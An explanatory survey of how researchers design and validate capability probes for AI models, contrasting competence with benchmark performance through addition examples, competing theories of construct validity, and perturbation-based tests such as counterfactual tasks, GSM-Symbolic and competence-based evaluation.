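# Testing AI Models for Underlying Competence: How Capability Probes Are Designed and Validated

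## Benchmark scores, performance and competence

A capability probe tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a particular ability, such as adding numbers, drawing analogies or understanding a concept. Researchers build such probes because benchmarks, the usual tests of AI, don't settle that question. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One well-known example, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, as Ananya describes in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. A capability probe may use similar tasks, but researchers choose them so that the results give evidence about whether the model has a stated ability, beyond success on the tasks themselves. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn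 from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

### Two programs that score 100%

Suppose a test consists of sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and two programs get every sum right. One program is a lookup table that stores the answers to all 10,000 (100 × 100) possible questions. The other adds column by column, as children learn to do at school. For 37 + 45, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 82. It repeats that step for as many columns as the numbers have.

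The two programs have the same performance, or how well a model does on a given task under given conditions. They differ in competence, the capacity to succeed across the whole range of relevant cases under suitable conditions. For addition, the relevant cases are all pairs of whole numbers, and the table covers 10,000 of them.

Many other tests would also fail to tell the programs apart. More sums from the same range would not help, because the table contains them all. Reversing the order of the numbers would not help either, unless the table stored each pair in only one order. If the tester writes the numbers as words, or replaces the digits with letters according to a key, both programs need an extra component to translate the question back into digits, and both succeed once they have it.

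Longer numbers separate the table from the column adder, because the table has no entry for 137 + 245 and the adder still works. But some longer sums can also be answered without real addition. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of neural networks that predict the output of short computer programs, describes memorising the two-digit sums and cutting longer numbers into two-digit pieces. For 1234 + 5612, the pieces give 68 and 46, and 6846 is correct. For 1234 + 5678, the right-hand pieces add up to 112, the carry gets lost, and the answer is 6812 instead of 6912. This trick would succeed on about half of random four-digit sums and about a quarter of six-digit sums. It is a shortcut, meaning that it gets right answers on a test without using the ability being tested. To detect it, a tester has to pick sums that carry from one two-digit piece to the next.

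A larger table could still pass a longer test, but the table grows quickly with the number of digits. Three-digit sums need a million entries and ten-digit sums need 10<sup>20</sup>, more than any computer could hold. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, chose numbers of up to 20 digits partly because there are too many to memorize.

Size does not rule out every rival explanation, however. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, take up a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their sums all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in all other cases. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and the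 person's past sums cannot settle which rule they were following. Similarly, a program that adds correctly up to twenty digits and then goes wrong would need hardly any more storage than one that always adds correctly, so passing the twenty-digit sums cannot exclude it. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on any finite set of harder cases cannot establish the rule. That seems logically right. In practice, a probe can still be useful without establishing the rule if it includes tasks on which the rival explanations that anyone has reason to take seriously (a table, a cutting trick, a limit on length) predict a different result from the ability itself.

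### Where the distinction comes from

The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the actual use of that language. He described an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by poor memory, distraction or slips of attention. Only that speaker's speech would directly reflect their knowledge. Real people make false starts and change their plans mid-sentence, so linguists have to infer the rules that speakers have mastered from imperfect speech. People who test AI models also have to infer competence from performance, but they often don't know whether the model has any competence to find, whereas Chomsky could take it as obvious that every speaker has mastered some grammar.

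In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people and machines work under different constraints, which a fair comparison has to allow for before treating a difference in behaviour as a difference in capacity. For example, an image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels while a person can answer freely, and the human eye sees sharply only at the centre of its field while a digital image may be equally sharp throughout. Firestone was responding to critics who took classifiers' errors that look absurd to people, such as labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough, as proof that the machines process images in a wholly different way.

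His examples from psychology show that such allowances can either reveal a capacity or strengthen the evidence that it is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that unsupported objects fall. But when researchers used puppet shows, which required no control of the hands, infants stared longer at objects that floated, as if surprised. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because signing removed the vocal obstacle, his failure to learn syntax was better evidence of a missing capacity.

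Because "knowledge" is an awkward word to use of a machine, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. They give the example of a student who passes an exam by cheating, without competence, and another who knows the subject but fails because of panic.

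### Crediting an absent ability and denying a present one

A probe should keep testers from crediting a model with an ability it lacks, as a teacher does when taking a cheating student's marks at face value, and from denying it an ability it has. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a single pass or failure is not enough to establish whether a model has a capacity.

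The best-known case of a performer being credited with a competence it lacked is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the story. An official German study declared the horse's abilities genuine in 1904, but the psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was reading small involuntary expressions that showed when to stop tapping.

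The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense by having a model identify which of two things a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree has crashed through a roof, and "it" now needs repair. Texts mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a model can find the answer from word statistics alone. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave a model called RoBERTa altered, nonsensical sentences that no person could be expected to answer. Ananya reports that it still chose correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

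A model that memorises sums can be distinguished from one that learns to add. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) reports a control experiment in which a small model was trained on sums with random answers, so that only memorising could help. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the model reproduced 87.8% of those answers, but its accuracy on other sums had not improved at all. Learning real addition took far fewer passes, which the paper presents as a sign that the model had found some method of calculating. Later research has found no single answer for all models, and *Semantic Deception* (2025) cites some results that favour memorisation and others that favour a general skill.

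Errors of denial are harder to spot, because a failed test seems to show directly that the model lacks the competence. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2025 sums of up to 100 digits, and the accuracy of every model that could not run code fell well below 100%. The mistakes suggest that the models were using a sound procedure with occasional slips, rather than something like a lookup table. Between 63% and 92% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came either from lining the two numbers up wrongly or from mishandling the carry in a borderline column, one whose digits add up to 9 or 10. The carrying errors largely fitted a simple model in which each borderline column has the same independent chance *p* of a slip, so a sum with *n* such columns comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were 2%, a sum with 20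 borderline columns would come out right about two times in three. Accuracy under such a procedure falls gradually as sums get longer, instead of collapsing past a certain point as it would with a table. A tester who records only the total score at 50 digits cannot tell which of these has happened.

A single network can contain both of the programs described above. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments on small networks that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still lowering their test scores, and the scores rose once further training had removed those answers.

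Some poor results could reflect either a lack of competence or a failure to show it. When Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, fell from 99.81% to 7.51%. They took this as evidence that the model was matching patterns instead of applying a rule. The drop shows that the skill depended heavily on ordinary digits. But the new version also requires the model to translate every symbol, an auxiliary demand that could cause failure by itself, and models trained in extended reasoning generally lost less accuracy. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a general method for ordinary numbers.

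Barman and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-32B a rule for column addition and told it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the rule correctly throughout in only 24 of those 90. A correct sum was therefore poor evidence that the model had applied the rule. The model may still have been able to add by another method. Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence depends on how general a method is, not on how closely it resembles the human one.

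One complaint is that researchers guard against crediting models with abilities they lack far more than against denying abilities they have. A related bias is to hold machines to a standard that people do not meet either, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that overestimating human competence can invalidate a comparison. Few people, for example, would add two 100-digit numbers in their heads without a mistake. Making an addition probe harder exposes more models that have only memorized answers, but it also fails more models that can add, so extra difficulty helps only when it is part of the ability being tested.

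### From a score to a claim about ability

Addition is a convenient but slightly misleading example because it is easy to define. Reasoning and understanding are constructs, which are attributes that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from results. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct, though theorists disagree about what this requires. For Mitchell, a test of analogical reasoning is valid to the extent that its scores predict the more general ability.

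Two faults threaten construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means a test leaves out important parts of the construct. For example, an addition test with only two-digit sums leaves out carrying across many columns. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct causes differences in score, as when a marking program rejects a correct sum because of how the model punctuated it.

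Underrepresentation can be hard to notice. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of 97.7–99.6% on two-digit sums for three versions of a model, and lower figures at four and six digits. The three versions got 96.8–100% of a set of sums with long chains of carrying right, but only 65.6–73.8% of sums whose digits hinted at a long chain without forming one. A test that included the first kind of sum but not the second would have missed this weakness.

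Factors unrelated to the skill being tested can raise or lower a score. The marking scheme that Bie and colleagues used accepts "1,234" but rejects "1 234", so two models that add equally well could get different marks because they format numbers differently. The scheme is deliberately lenient elsewhere, and passes a reply that suggests the correct answer, 1234, but settles on 9999.

How much the difference between performance and competence matters depends on what someone wants to predict. A score supports predictions about similar tasks. A program that gets every two-digit sum right will very probably get the next one right, and a shop that only adds pairs of two-digit prices has no reason to care whether the program looks up its answers in a table. A claim that the program can add goes further, because people rely on it for kinds of numbers that nobody has tested. Yan and colleagues mention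 drug dose calculation as a case where hidden arithmetic errors could do harm.

Two models with nearly equal scores can perform quite differently when the task changes. On 214 school word problems, Barman and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% directly and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. They then had each model write a general formula for a matching problem and apply its own formula to the new numbers. The larger model got 86.9% right and the smaller one 72.0%. When the same problems used much larger quantities, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%.

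## Defining the ability and judging whether a test measures it

Qwen3-32B's scores of 91.6% and 43.5% on word problems are success rates under particular conditions, and neither is the model's ability to solve such problems. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) describes benchmark results as inferences, not direct measurements. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability relies on some theory of what capability is. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several such theories for AI models, and these lead to different conclusions in some simple cases.

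### What a claim of ability says

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) treats a capability as a disposition, a stable property concerning what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass is fragile because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. To measure fragility, an engineer strikes glasses of the same type with varying force and records how often they break.

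Voudouris and colleagues write the quantity to be measured as *p*(*v* | π, θ). This is the probability that an AI model shows a behaviour *v*, given the properties of the task and its setting (π) and the hidden properties of the model that help to determine the outcome (θ). If the ability is arithmetic, *v* is giving the correct answer. The tester uses the same model throughout, so θ stays fixed, and varies π. For arithmetic, they suggest varying the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying. The capability is then the whole relationship between these demands and the chance of success. A tester can also summarise it, for instance by the largest number of steps at which the model still nearly always succeeds.

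The simple model of carrying errors described earlier has this form, with the number of borderline columns belonging to π and the chance of a slip in each one belonging to θ. A system with a slip rate of 2% gets 90% of sums right when they have five borderline columns and 49% when they have 35. With a slip rate of 1%, the figures are 95% and 70%. Unlike an average score, the slip rate does not depend on how many long sums the test includes, and it can also be used to predict accuracy on sums longer than any in the test.

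Voudouris and colleagues compare an average benchmark score to a crude way of measuring the temperature of tea. Someone dips eight odd indicators into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a hand, finds that five react, and reports a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would give a higher number, but so might a different set of indicators. To do better, a tester has to decide what makes a task demanding before seeing the model's results, because otherwise "difficult" just means that the model failed. In most areas nobody yet knows which properties make tasks hard for language models, and Voudouris and colleagues call this the central scientific challenge for their approach.

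Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, instead propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They require trying so that accidental successes don't count. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

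Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt to add if adding is the best explanation for it, without assuming that models have intentions. Under the behavioural test they propose, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't, such as writing "plus" for "+". The model that always outputs 57 fails the first half of the test. A model whose answers are always one too low passes both halves, so it counts as trying to add and failing.

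Under the full definition, a model has an ability if there is some set of background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The tester therefore asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the remaining outputs are reliably correct under any one set.

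Discarding outputs that don't count as attempts can let a program pass a test of addition without being able to add. A program that computes quus, the operation from Kripke's puzzle, adds correctly when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise answers 5. Its answer to 68 + 57 stays at 5 when the tester changes 68 to 69, so under the behavioural test, that answer doesn't count as an attempt. With numbers from 0 to 99, the tester would discard about two thirds of the program's answers and find nearly all the rest correct. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about crediting a model with an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of questions, but the tester still has to decide what range is wide enough.

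Millière and Rathkopf's definition, the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, is the shortest of the three, and it depends mostly on which conditions count as ideal. They want to exclude causes of failure that are not part of the ability, such as extra demands made by the test, too little computation, and interference from another process in the same network.

### Lookup tables, tools and long reasoning

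On the dispositional view, the earlier table of sums for all pairs of numbers below 100 has a success rate of 100% for numbers of up to two digits and zero for longer ones. Whether to call that "being able to add" is then mostly a choice of words. Millière and Rathkopf are stricter. They write in the preprint of their paper that a language model relying on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not apply what it had memorised to new cases.

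Harding and Sharadin are more lenient. They imagine a man called Kevin who has memorised every Ming vase, and think it fair to say that he can detect forgeries. If Kevin has memorised only the vases that one auctioneer handles, he can detect forgeries in that job but lacks the general ability.

This disagreement is limited to finite tasks such as two-digit addition. Millière and Rathkopf object that the table fails on new cases, and Harding and Sharadin credit memorisation only where there are no new cases. Since there are infinitely many whole numbers, every table leaves out nearly all sums, so a table cannot add in general under either definition. For two-digit addition, Harding and Sharadin would credit the table. Millière and Rathkopf's objection doesn't apply there, because a table can include every sum, but their emphasis on general and flexible computation suggests that they would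 still not credit it.

A model that gets long sums right only with a calculator is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes a list of text fragments and scores each possible next fragment. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt and any external program that runs the model's code. Their definition requires only one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds. Read literally, it implies that the model itself can do long addition as soon as someone connects a calculator, which seems too generous. The test for trying does not prevent this, because the answer changes with the numbers and not with the wording.

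Voudouris and colleagues avoid the problem by making the tester specify the system first. A model with tools is a different system from the model alone, and has different capabilities. They also list tool availability among the properties of the context, so a tester could instead treat the calculator as one of the conditions to vary. Either way, the tester keeps the results with and without it separate. On Millière and Rathkopf's definition, the answer would depend on the ability being tested. A calculator can remove an irrelevant obstacle in a test of reasoning through word problems, but in a test of addition it does what the tester wants to measure.

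Researchers agree more about a model that succeeds only when it can write out a long chain of reasoning. Harding and Sharadin hold that such a model has the ability, because the reasoning affects only how likely an attempt is to succeed, not whether the model tries. Millière and Rathkopf compare the model to a student who cannot solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. Voudouris and colleagues treat time for deliberation as a property of the context that a tester can vary like any other.

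Varying the model's reasoning time seems most informative, because the phrase "ideal conditions" sets no upper limit on reasoning. A model that can check answers but can find them only by trying every possibility might eventually solve many puzzles, and few people would call that skill at puzzles. Testers can avoid this problem by stating how much reasoning the model used.

A model may also fail because developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech. Voudouris and colleagues separate capabilities, which vary with the demands of a task, from propensities, which vary with incentives, such as whether the user gives a moral justification. Harding and Sharadin say training a model to refuse mostly changes whether it tries, and leaves the ability in place.

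Harding and Sharadin also discuss a counterexample. If the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, people would probably say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One amendment, which they borrow from earlier philosophical work, is to require that the model might actually take some action that would lead to success.

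### Three accounts of a valid test

After specifying the system, the range of cases and the amount of reasoning a claim covers, a tester still has to check that the test provides evidence about that claim. This is harder for reasoning than for addition, because addition has an agreed rule. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of human abilities and developed three main accounts of construct validity.

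The oldest account, published by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, holds that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of laws and correlations that connects it with other constructs and with observable things. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies this idea to testing. The tester first writes down how the ability should relate to other abilities and to particular tasks, and then checks whether the scores show those relations. If reasoning and working memory are expected to correlate, models that score well on one should tend to score well on the other.

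Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane developed the inferential account, in which validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores rather than to the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion but not another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts Kane's version to machine learning. The researcher states the conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

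Suppose a model gets 99% of a sample of two-digit sums right and someone concludes that it can add. This conclusion rests on three inferences. The first is that the model can do two-digit sums in general, which requires a large enough random sample that the model has not seen in training. The second is that it can do other kinds of sums, such as longer ones or sums in words, which requires evidence that it is still accurate on those. The third is that doing these tasks amounts to being able to add, which requires an argument that they cover what "addition" means. If any of these inferences fails, the conclusion is unsupported.

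Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the method to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to measure progress in image recognition. When another team built a new test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it than on the old one, but their ranking stayed the same. Studies with other image collections found a similar pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are better evidence of how models rank in accuracy than of how accurate any model is in general.

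Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed the causal account in 2004. Under this account, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature is real and heat makes the mercury expand. To validate a probe of reasoning, researchers would need evidence that the models have such an attribute and that it causes their scores.

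The same test can be faulty for different reasons under different accounts. Suppose the questions of a reasoning test and a memory test have both leaked into the training data of some models. Those models do well on both tests, so the scores correlate, as the network predicts. On the causal account, neither test is valid for these models, because memorised answers are producing the scores. On the inferential account, the conclusion fails because the questions were not independent of the models. A tester who looked only at the correlations would miss this problem, but the nomological account also requires that independence as part of checking a test's content.

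### Freiesleben's argument for the nomological account

Freiesleben argues that the nomological account best suits current research on language models, starting from how people interpret results. When a developer says that a model can reason, readers understand the word as they would for a person. They expect the model to solve a wide range of problems and to have related abilities. Claims like this need a standard of validity, and Freiesleben considers the three accounts above as candidates.

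He rejects the causal account because it requires too much of a language model. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Studies of models' internal workings might find such an attribute, but so far they have mainly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition.

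A defender of the causal account could accept this and stop attributing abilities to models. Freiesleben thinks that is too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. The defender could instead treat an ability as only a pattern of behaviour. But success on one kind of task does not cause success on another, so only statistical relations would remain, and the causal account would be much the same as the nomological one.

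The inferential account avoids the question of what exists inside a model. Freiesleben objects that it does little to define reasoning, because it focuses on the conclusions people draw from scores. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them, so the two accounts are more complementary than opposed. Freiesleben agrees that they are compatible, and gives the network priority only while the meaning of the abilities is disputed.

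The remaining premise is that a nomological network can give "reasoning" a meaning without anyone having to find it inside a model. To show how, Freiesleben uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted theory that arranges human mental abilities in three levels. The lowest level consists of narrow tasks, which for reasoning include continuing a sequence, judging logical syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. Reasoning is on the middle level with other broad abilities, such as working memory, processing speed and retrieval from long-term memory. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which accounts for the way scores on the broad abilities tend to rise and fall together.

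Under this proposal, researchers would first build a test for each narrow task. One item might be to give the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 (the answer is 21). They would check that the items represent the task well and that separately developed tests of the same task agree. They would then take a weighted average of the task scores to get a reasoning score. Finally, they would compare reasoning scores with scores for other abilities across many models. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

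When the results don't match the theory, either the tests or the theory could be wrong, and the data alone can't settle which. Freiesleben recommends suspecting the tests first, since benchmark design still lacks established methods of validation. His example is a model that scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which some studies suggest happens. Such a model is weaker evidence of a mismatch than he implies, because a positive correlation across many models allows exceptions.

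#### Objections to the network

Borsboom's main objection is that a network of relations may fit more than one construct. Many abilities could correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence, and a test of any of them would pass. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have used fairly simple networks because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas researchers can give a model as many as they like. More tests would exclude some candidate abilities. But researchers still need a theory to predict each new relation in advance, and running more tests does not provide one. If newer models are better at almost everything, most of the added correlations would be positive whatever the tests measured.

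Another objection is that a network drawn from people may not fit language models. Freiesleben and Zezulka themselves say it is still unclear how a language model's "cognition" works and whether it is comparable to ours, and they warn against simply giving models tests designed for humans. Freiesleben defends the human theory as a well-tested starting point that keeps "reasoning" close to what readers expect it to mean. He accepts that researchers may later have to revise the network for models.

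The human network may describe models badly, but by his own account, changing the network changes the meaning of the construct. If researchers revise it until it fits models, a high score for "reasoning" may no longer mean what readers assume, which is the problem the argument was meant to solve. Researchers could reduce the confusion by stating which human relations failed to hold for models, but they would then be asking readers to give up part of the word's ordinary meaning.

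#### Causal claims without a known mechanism

Freiesleben's case against the causal account assumes that a causal claim about a model's abilities needs an identified mechanism inside the model. The dispositional view gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Voudouris and colleagues also require a cause, in that properties of the system and the task must together produce the behaviour. But they hold that a tester can show this without knowing how the system works inside, just as people knew that hard blows break glass long before they understood its structure. For example, if a tester gives an unchanged model sums that differ only in the amount of carrying, and accuracy falls as the carrying increases, the tester has good evidence that carrying causes errors.

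Freiesleben considers causes inside the model and causal links between behaviours. In an experiment like this one, the tester changes a feature of the task and observes the effect on a fixed system, which involves neither. So the premise is too strong as it stands.

However, the experiment shows only that differences in the *task* cause differences in success, while Borsboom's causal account requires that differences in the *attribute* do so. To show that two models score differently because one reasons better, researchers would have to change the attribute in a model or rule out the other differences between the two as the cause. They would also need to know what makes a reasoning problem demanding. The length of the numbers and the amount of carrying are obvious candidates for addition, but there is no agreed list for reasoning.

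The causal account therefore looks usable for narrow abilities whose demands researchers can identify and vary. For reasoning in general, the nomological account seems the better choice for now, mainly because the alternatives require knowledge that nobody has. Researchers can also combine the two, since a nomological network can include links between a construct and observable features of tasks, and experiments can establish some of those links. That would partly answer Borsboom's complaint that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size".

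### How benchmark authors define and defend their tests

Benchmark papers mostly fall well short of any of these standards. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one, and 29 expert reviewers assessed them.

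Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning the thing measured has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition. A contested definition is not in itself a fault, since it still tells readers what the score is about. Reasoning, one of the most common subjects at 18.5% of the benchmarks, is a clear example of an ability that researchers may define differently.

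The reviewers found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, but they counted generously. A paper could qualify just by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others on similar subjects, which is the closest most came to checking a nomological network. In 31.2%, the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which bears on whether results carry over to actual use.

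Even the most basic inference, that results on the test questions would hold for similar questions, often lacked support. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 12.3% of the papers, all the questions came from readily available data, and in another 27.0%, some did. Even a large set of questions chosen this way may not represent the task.

These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that two reviewers assessed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so it describes academic practice better than the tests that AI developers run on their own models.

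Bean and colleagues examine in detail the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems whose creators also call it useful for probing "informal reasoning". Bean and colleagues find it generally valid as a measure of performance on school maths questions, although models have probably seen some of the problems in training. To support the wider claim about reasoning, they recommend that the creators explain how maths problems relate to logical reasoning in general, and rate how much each problem depends on reasoning and how much on reading comprehension.

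## Testing one rule across many problems and wordings

Each word problem in GSM8K has a single fixed form, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with those particular problems. To check, a tester can keep the rule behind the problems and vary everything that should not matter, such as names, sentence order or word choice. A model should still answer correctly if it applies the rule, but fail on some versions if it relies on a shortcut. This is the most common design for catching shortcuts. A problem family consists of all the problems governed by one rule, including larger ones and equivalent wordings.

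### From minimal pairs to counterfactual tasks

The oldest form is the minimal pair, two questions that differ in one small detail that changes the right answer. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of such pairs. In the earlier example of the tree and the roof, "it" refers to the roof if someone has to get it repaired, and to the tree if they have to get it removed. A model that always picks the same noun gets only one of the two right. But a model could still get both right by relying on word statistics, which also link removing with trees.

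*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to ten existing language datasets. Experts made small edits to the test questions, usually ones that changed the answer. In one example, an astronaut's career followed a normal course "once" NASA had picked her. Replacing "once" with "before" reversed the order of events. The specialised models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions. Gardner and colleagues also measured how often a model got every question in a contrast set right, which they called contrast consistency. They warned that contrast sets can show that a model has the wrong rule but not that it has the right one.

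CheckList, a toolkit that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published the same year, generates many test sentences from templates. Some of its tests require the answer to stay the same after an edit, and others require it to change in a particular direction.

Counterfactual tasks change a background assumption but keep the general procedure. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 of them, including addition in base 9. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. Other tasks swapped the knights and bishops in chess openings, or used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, did consistently worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones.

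A model could fail at base 9 because it misread the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question that also depends on the altered assumption, such as which number follows a given number in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misreading probably does not explain most of its failures.

Practice seems to have mattered. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. But most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did well on an ordinary task generally did well on its altered version too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recitation can coexist in the same model.

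Later models still have this weakness to some degree. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when a problem's premises contradicted what two small models had memorised, one model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the other's from 64.2% to 36.0%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that, among the much stronger models of late 2026, answering the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepting a false premise accounted for 8% of wrong answers and less than 1% of all answers collected.

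#### Changing the numbers in GSM8K

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They tested 25 models and reported lower accuracy on the new problems than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, but they concluded that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

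The evidence for that conclusion now looks weaker. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which can make the arithmetic harder. Allowing for number size removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases, so some models may have struggled with the arithmetic rather than with an unfamiliar version of the problem.

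Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine that result. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a smaller but still substantial effect. A misleading extra detail lowered the average accuracy of 38 models on graduate economics problems from 55.2% to 43.6%.

### Competence-based evaluation

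In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) require a model to succeed across a whole family of problems to pass. They start from a rule instead of a set of published questions, and a program called a generator produces new problems of any size that follow the rule.

Their main example is the order of people in a line. The generator puts *n* names in a random order, lists the *n* − 1 facts about neighbours in scrambled order, and adds a question about the two people at the ends. In a four-person problem, the facts might be that Cal is in front of Dan, Amy is in front of Bob, and Bob is in front of Cal. The question would be whether Amy is in front of Dan, and the answer is yes. Because the generator sets the order, it can produce an exact answer key without human judgement.

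The generator then writes a second version with the same question and answer. It turns some of the sentences around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles the order of the sentences and the list of names again.

Freer rewordings need a separate check that the answer has not changed. For *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, a language model rewrites each problem, and the new version is kept only if a solver program still gets the original answer. Even a simple generator can produce a faulty problem. Jiang and Zhai give an eight-person example in which Mark is behind Donna, although the rest of the line requires Donna to be behind Mark, so the answer does not follow. Such errors cannot be common, because GPT-4.1 got 98% of the reworded four-person problems right.

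Suppose a problem has versions numbered from 0 to *K*, and let *C<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if the model gets version *k* right and 0 if it doesn't. The model meets the condition for competence on that problem only if

*C*<sub>0</sub> = *C*<sub>1</sub> = … = *C<sub>K</sub>* = 1.

To meet the condition for the family, it must do this for every problem of every size, so it fails if it gets even one answer wrong.

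#### Why average accuracy can hide instability

With two versions of each yes-or-no problem, there are three possible outcomes. Jiang and Zhai write *R* for the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, *D* for the share in which it gets both wrong, and *U* for the share in which it gets exactly one right. These add up to 1, and they give two further measures:

- mean accuracy = *R* + *U*/2
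- invariance = *R* + *D*

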